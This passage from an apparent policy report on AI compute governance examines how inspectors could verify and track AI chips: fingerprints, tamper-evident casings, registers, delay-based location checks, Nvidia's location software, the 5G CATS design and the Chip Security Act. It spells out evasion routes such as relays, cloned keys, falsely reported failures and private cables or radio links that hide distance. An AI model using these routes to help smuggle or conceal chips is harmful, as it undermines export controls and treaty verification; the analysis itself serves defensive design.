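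Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents relays from defeating location checks. They have in mind a proxy at a permitted site that answers for a chip elsewhere, and the proxy would have the wrong fingerprint if it ran the test itself. In a chip inspection, however, the stand-in could pass the test to the registered chip, which has the right fingerprint. A fingerprint exposes a copied key, but inspectors can catch this kind of relay only by setting a tight time limit or cutting off all outside connections during the test.

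Visiting inspectors can cut the connection more easily. They could put the chip in their own test server, with their own power supply and no network cable, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. If they still get an answer, it comes from something inside the enclosure. Using their own server also prevents the operator's software from replying on the chip's behalf. They could save the signed report and check the certificate with Nvidia later, so the enclosure would not need an internet connection.

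Two fingerprint runs on each of 60 chips would take about six minutes. Removing the chips, fitting them to a test board and cooling them would take much longer, and different models may need different boards. Inspectors could reduce the work by testing a whole server at once, but they would then have to make sure the stand-in was not getting its answers from the selected chip in another slot.

### What packaging can add

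Tamper-evident packaging is a casing or seal that shows damage if someone opens it. It could help protect a key, because an operator would have to open the casing before working on the chip inside. But after extracting the key, the operator could hide the damaged original and show inspectors a clean chip in an intact casing. Shavit's damage check has the same weakness against cloned keys.

The casing therefore needs its own identifier. A manufacturer could mix flakes into it at random, as Sandia did for missile tags, and inspectors could record the pattern at the factory. A substitute chip would then have a casing with the wrong pattern. To fix the mismatch, the operator would have to transfer the original casing onto the substitute, which should leave damage on the object that the inspectors examine.

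A seal around a whole server could reveal that a chip inside had been swapped, which a tag on the outside could not. But the sealed case would have to allow for cooling, and every repair would break the seal. Inspectors would need to attend repairs or let operators replace whole servers and keep the faulty ones for examination.

This technology is not ready to withstand the strongest opponents. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It describes robust protection against tampering as essential but still an open challenge, and says the opponents might include states. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

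The table assumes the operator's forgeries can pass a visual check. "Isolated" means the device is in the inspectors' own test server with no outside connection. "Probably" and "possibly" mark checks that nobody has tested against a determined operator.

| Check | Replica that does not work | Working chip with another chip's label | Stand-in with a cloned key | Relay to the selected chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
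| Printed label | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Serial number read through the operator's server | Catches it | Unreliable | Misses it | Misses it |
| Attestation through the operator's server | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Attestation, isolated | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Fingerprint through the operator's server | Catches it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it | Misses it |
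| Fingerprint, isolated | Catches it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it | Catches it |
| Tamper-evident casing with a registered pattern | Possibly catches it | Possibly catches it | Possibly catches it | Possibly catches it |

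## Proposals for tracking chips between inspections

The tests in the previous section can identify a chip during an inspection, but they cannot show where it was the month before. Researchers, companies and American legislators have proposed ways to follow chips between inspections, ranging from a shared list of serial numbers to a radio inside the chip. Nvidia's location software is already in use. Most of the others are designs on paper, or methods from nuclear and missile inspections that nobody has tried on AI chips.

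### Keeping the chip register current

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out rules for a chip register. The rules cover any group of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing power than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would move these chips into declared sites and submit a list of their locations, types, quantities, identifying numbers and network connections. It would then send an updated list at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

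The table applies these rules to the whole life of a chip. The entries for manufacture and sale draw on Scher and Thiergart, who want firms to document every handover from the factory onwards and owners to report each sale. The entry for repairs extends both proposals.

| Event | What goes in the register | How an operator could exploit a false or missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The number of every finished chip | Inspectors can never select a chip that was left out |
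| Sale | The new owner and address | A shell company "buys" the chips and disappears |
| Move | Both sites and the date, 14 days ahead | Chips "in transit" are out of reach at both ends |
| Repair | The old chip's number, the new chip's number and the server | A swapped chip looks like unfinished paperwork |
| Scrapping | The chip's number and proof of its destruction | A working chip leaves the register |

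A list up to 90 days old would give an operator many excuses for a missing chip. Requiring the operator to report planned moves in advance removes most of them. If inspectors find a chip missing and the operator gave no notice, the operator has broken the rules, even if it meant to report the move in its next update.

Nobody has built such a register. Scher and Thiergart think one could be running in less than a year, but they expect the first count to be difficult because companies have already sold millions of AI chips with no central record of where they went. Avellar and Grunewald want the US Commerce Department to start one for exported chips. They would like it to include chips resold from one country to another, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. In the meantime, auditors could trace a random sample of chips through export licences, invoices, waybills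 and warehouse receipts. This would expose smugglers whose papers contradict one another, but not those who forge a consistent set.

### Honest failures as cover

Chips break, so some registered chips will be missing from their servers for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research computing centre. The centre physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or about five chips. With so few replacements at a single site, the rate elsewhere could be quite different. O'Gara and colleagues describe the failure rate in large clusters as "non-negligible" but give no number. A company that trains models at full load around the clock may well lose a larger share of its chips than a research centre.

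The true failure rate matters because an operator could report working chips as broken and secretly keep them. At a rate of 0.45%, about 450 of an operator's 100,000 chips would fail each year. If the operator reported twice that many failures, it would need about nine years to collect the 4,030 chips in the earlier example. If the true rate were 4.5%, doubling the reported figure would yield that many in about 11 months. Chance alone would usually change the yearly total by only a few dozen chips. Inspectors are much more likely to err by assuming the wrong normal rate, so they would need separate failure records for each chip model, preferably from several operators.

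Chip failures also give an operator an excuse during an inspection. Suppose inspectors draw 60 numbers from a list that is 90 days old, and the operator says that one of the chips has since died. At the 0.45% rate, an honest operator would have to say this in about 6% of inspections, and would have to report two or more dead chips in only 0.2%. The operator with 4,030 illicit chips would have to explain away two or three on average, which should make inspectors suspicious. At a rate of 4.5%, however, two or more of the 60 chips would have failed in about 14% of inspections of honest operators, so the excuse would be believable.

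Inspectors can test the excuse by asking for the dead chip. Under the draft treaty, the operator would have to keep it until inspectors certified its destruction, and could not salvage or resell its parts without permission. An operator could keep a year's worth of dead chips on a few shelves in a sealed room until inspectors came to collect them. Alternatively, the manufacturer could require the operator to return each dead chip before receiving a replacement, or soon afterwards if the operator could not wait.

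Dead chips are the hardest to identify. A chip needs power to sign a message or produce a fingerprint, so inspectors would have to rely on its label, its casing and any number they could read from the silicon. An operator could put a working chip's label on a broken chip and hand over the broken one in its place. If the register were complete, the operator would gain nothing, because the broken chip would have its own number and would still have to be accounted for. The operator would therefore need broken chips that were not in the register. Chips that failed before the register began would be an obvious source, so inspectors should collect those too.

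### How far away a chip can be

Delay-based location checks use the speed of light to set an upper bound on how far a chip can be from a known point. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, a "landmark server", whose position the inspectors know, sends the chip an unpredictable message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. By repeating this from several landmark servers, inspectors can work out the area the chip must be in.

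At the speed of signals in optical fibre, each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

For example, if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is no more than 800 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables do not run straight and equipment along the route adds delay.

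The next table shows how much a move would lengthen the round trip if the landmark server were next to the chip's original site and the new cable ran straight.

| Where the chip goes | Distance | Added round trip |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring hall | 200 metres | 0.002 milliseconds |
| A warehouse across town | 20 kilometres | 0.2 milliseconds |
| From Singapore to Kuala Lumpur | 300 kilometres | 3 milliseconds |
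| From Singapore to Guangzhou | 2,600 kilometres | 26 milliseconds |

Congestion and route changes can easily alter an internet round-trip time by a millisecond or more. That variation would hide a move across town, but not a move to Guangzhou. Delay checks therefore suit export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. They are much less useful against an operator who moves chips to the next building before an inspection.

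An operator can always delay a reply, but this gains little if regulators assume the worst whenever the delay is too long to rule out a forbidden location, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Faster replies are a more serious threat. Suppose honest chips in Kuala Lumpur take 10 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore because the route is indirect, so the server has to accept replies that slow. An operator who rented a direct private cable could then answer from up to 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through glass, so a chain of radio links could extend this to nearly 1,500 kilometres. Adding landmark servers in more directions would make it harder to fake a consistent position.

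The check also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key or tampered with the landmark servers. It cannot locate a chip that is switched off or in a crate. Some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for location checks. An operator might reasonably refuse to connect such machines just for a foreign server's location check.

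Money is less of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald quote estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmark servers. Engineers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a system for international agreements would take two to four years, mainly because a government might be able to extract the keys from existing chips.

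### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to let data centres monitor the health of their chips. It can also estimate which country a chip is in by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips.

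A smuggler would choose not to use Nvidia's tracking tool while it was optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, so that the Commerce Department could use the results in audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that their chips were still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a customer would face.

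The software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator can remove it or switch it off. It could still be useful, because inspectors can follow up when a chip stops reporting. They would need to know which chips should be reporting. They would also need rules on how long a chip could go without reporting during repairs or network faults, because otherwise an operator could blame any gap on a fault.

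### A radio inside the chip

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, which puts a 5G mobile radio, a cryptographic unit and a cut-off switch in the same package as the AI chip. A licensed phone company would run a separate 5G base station at each approved site. The inspectors' server would send its challenge through the base station, and the chip would reply by radio without using the operator's server, software or network.

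The main aim is to make honest replies take a consistent time. To avoid rejecting slow but honest replies, the server sets a cut-off that 99.9% of honest replies meet. Any gap between the fastest honest reply and this cut-off lets an operator hide extra distance, at 100 kilometres per millisecond. In the researchers' simulations, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, enough to hide more than 3,900 kilometres of cable. Their design reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, and the server rejected every reply that came through a 300-kilometre relay.

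After each successful check, the chip would receive a lease, which is a signed permission to keep working for a limited time. If the lease ran out, the switch would stop the chip from computing. Rajaraman and colleagues chose leases because an earlier design permanently erased a chip's key after one failed check, which would eventually disable compliant chips too. Their server flags a chip for investigation only if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, this would happen to a compliant chip in about one of every million sets of 1,000 checks.

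Even temporary stops could disrupt a large training run, because its chips depend on one another's results and a few stopped chips could stall all the rest. One honest reply in 1,000 misses the cut-off, so about four of the 4,030 chips in such a run would fail each round of checks. Operators would therefore want each lease to last through several checks. If failures are independent, only one chip in a million would fail two particular checks in a row. But longer leases would also give a relocated chip more time to work, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave the length of the lease for regulators to decide.

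None of this hardware exists yet. The researchers simulated one chip at a time on an otherwise idle base station, whereas a real one might serve thousands. They left out two radio features that should make replies faster, and they have not simulated the check that compares the chip's reported base station with the phone company's records. The design assumes a tamper-resistant package and would not help with the millions of chips already in use. It would also miss short moves, because its 260-kilometre margin is large enough to hide a relay from a neighbouring city.

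### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

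On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who say that he was the last legislator whose consent was needed and that the act had changed very little. The act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has done so every year for half a century, so the act's prospects are good.

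The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way of knowing where chips are, but not necessarily delay-based checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the department could use site inspections, sworn statements from companies or location signals from the chips. A sworn statement would add little protection against a buyer willing to fake a lease or a warehouse full of servers. The bill also gives nobody the power to switch off a chip that is not where it should be. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House, plans a stricter bill that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before it connected.

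The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly comply, though they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers suggests that tracking chips by country is feasible, but does not show that the tracking would withstand an operator trying to defeat it.

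Other objections concern trust and trade. Nvidia has said that it does not install "secret tracking devices" in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that there are any. A government that did not trust Nvidia's attestation would also doubt its location software.

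Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, argues that tracking and other new controls could push customers towards Chinese chips. He voted in 1998 for strict export rules on American satellites, and says that foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. If the same happened with AI chips, tracking would cover a shrinking share of the world's stock. That risk is smaller under an agreement covering every major chipmaker, because customers could not avoid tracking by changing supplier.

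### Asking for a named chip back

The random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, described earlier, need no new technology. The Commerce Department or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers from a register, and the owners would have a day or two to send in those chips. Officials would check each chip and send it back. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive at all, they would investigate or inspect the site.

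Each request must name a particular chip, because an owner who had sold most of its chips to a smuggler could satisfy repeated requests for "any H100" with the few it had left. To satisfy a request that named a chip, it would need that chip or a convincing forgery. If 4,030 of an owner's 100,000 chips were in another country, 56 requests would have a 90% chance of naming at least one of them, just as 56 inspections would. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, such as FedEx or DHL, so that the owner could not easily hide where the parcel came from.

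The method tests whether the owner can still get hold of the chip, but not which building it was in. An operator who had moved chips to a secret site in the same country could return any of them on time. A shorter deadline would limit how far away the chips could be, but an honest operator needs time to shut down a server and pack the chip safely.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips. At the rate they cite, an operator with 100,000 chips might replace 450 a year, and sixty requests a year would add about 13% to that. Removing one chip may still interrupt the work of the other seven in its server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department lend the owner a spare while the original is away. An operator worried about spying might refuse to install a chip supplied by a foreign government, and might not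 trust its own chip after that government had kept it for several days.

The receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An international inspectorate would have to set up its own offices, since few governments would want to send their chips to a rival's embassy.

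### Visits, cameras and guarded entrances

The remaining proposals put inspectors or their equipment at the site. They differ in the kinds of evasion they address and the burdens they impose on the operator.

| Measure | Evasion it limits | Evasion it leaves open | Main cost | Operator's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Clearing the site or preparing replicas after a warning | Using chips elsewhere between visits | Inspectors' time and travel | Secrecy: visitors may see confidential work |
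| Remote video | Removing racks when no inspector is there | Fake footage, or real footage of replicas | Cameras, secure connections and people to review the footage | Secrecy: the pictures reveal layouts and customers' equipment |
| Jointly monitored entrances | Taking chips out or bringing stand-ins in | Exchanging chips already inside | Guards and searches at every door | Uptime: searches delay repairs and deliveries |
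| Fewer, declared sites | Spreading chips over more places than inspectors can visit | Forbidden work inside a declared site | Moving the chips and compensating their owners | Security: a few large sites are easier to attack |

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but would save them for the riskiest exports because they take so much labour. Under their procedure, the company uploads its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors before they arrive. Requesting these papers would warn the operator of a surprise visit. It would be better for operators to keep the papers permanently on file with the inspectorate and update them along with the register.

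Inspectors also need a right of entry. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. He added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is investigating. A seller can stop selling to a customer that refuses inspection, but it cannot make the customer show the chips it already has. A treaty could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

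Remote video costs less than a visit. Inspectors can install fixed cameras or direct a staff member carrying a camera through the data centre. They might ask the staff member to turn into a particular aisle, open a rack or hold up a code the inspectors have just read out. These unpredictable requests make it difficult to pass off an old recording as live, but software that generates realistic video may soon be able to follow them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage and placing each one in view of another. They would add laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around stored material, so that an operator would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

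Video is better at showing that nothing has moved than at showing what is in a rack. A camera could film a replica's label without revealing that the replica does not work. Inspectors on a video call could ask staff to start a server, but they could not isolate it from outside connections as they could on their own bench. Fixed cameras are therefore most useful after a visit, when inspectors have confirmed which chips are in the room.

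Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors and operators jointly monitor every entrance chips could pass through, to stop an operator from bringing in clean substitutes or taking out used chips. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could use them, and that such a system could be ready in under two years. They would also point more cameras at the chips inside the halls to show whether anyone removed, added or altered one, which would cover exchanges between halls.

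Few loose chips would normally have a legitimate reason to enter or leave a site. A site with 100,000 chips and an annual replacement rate of 0.45% would send out about nine dead chips a week and receive nine replacements. Guards could check each of these against the register. They would be much busier when the operator was expanding, because thousands of chips might arrive within a few days. They would also have to search staff, visitors and waste.

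Guarding entrances is practical only if there are not too many. Scher and colleagues would therefore require governments to gather large groups of chips into declared sites that inspectors could reach from an international airport within perhaps 12 hours. If inspectors could not keep up, governments would have to merge sites. As far as possible, the sites would not contain other kinds of computer, so that unexpected equipment would stand out. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

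The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, to spare small users. To keep all 4,030 chips in the earlier example within this limit, an operator would have to spread them over at least 252 places. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single group of 16 would take about a week to complete the largest training run the treaty allows without approval. The treaty's outright ban starts at 100 times that amount of computation, which would take the same group nearly two years.

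Concentrating chips at a few large sites also creates a military vulnerability, because the sites are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the country that owns the sites may see it as a reason to refuse. Technical progress could weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many separate locations, and expect that inspectors may eventually have to monitor quite small groups of chips.
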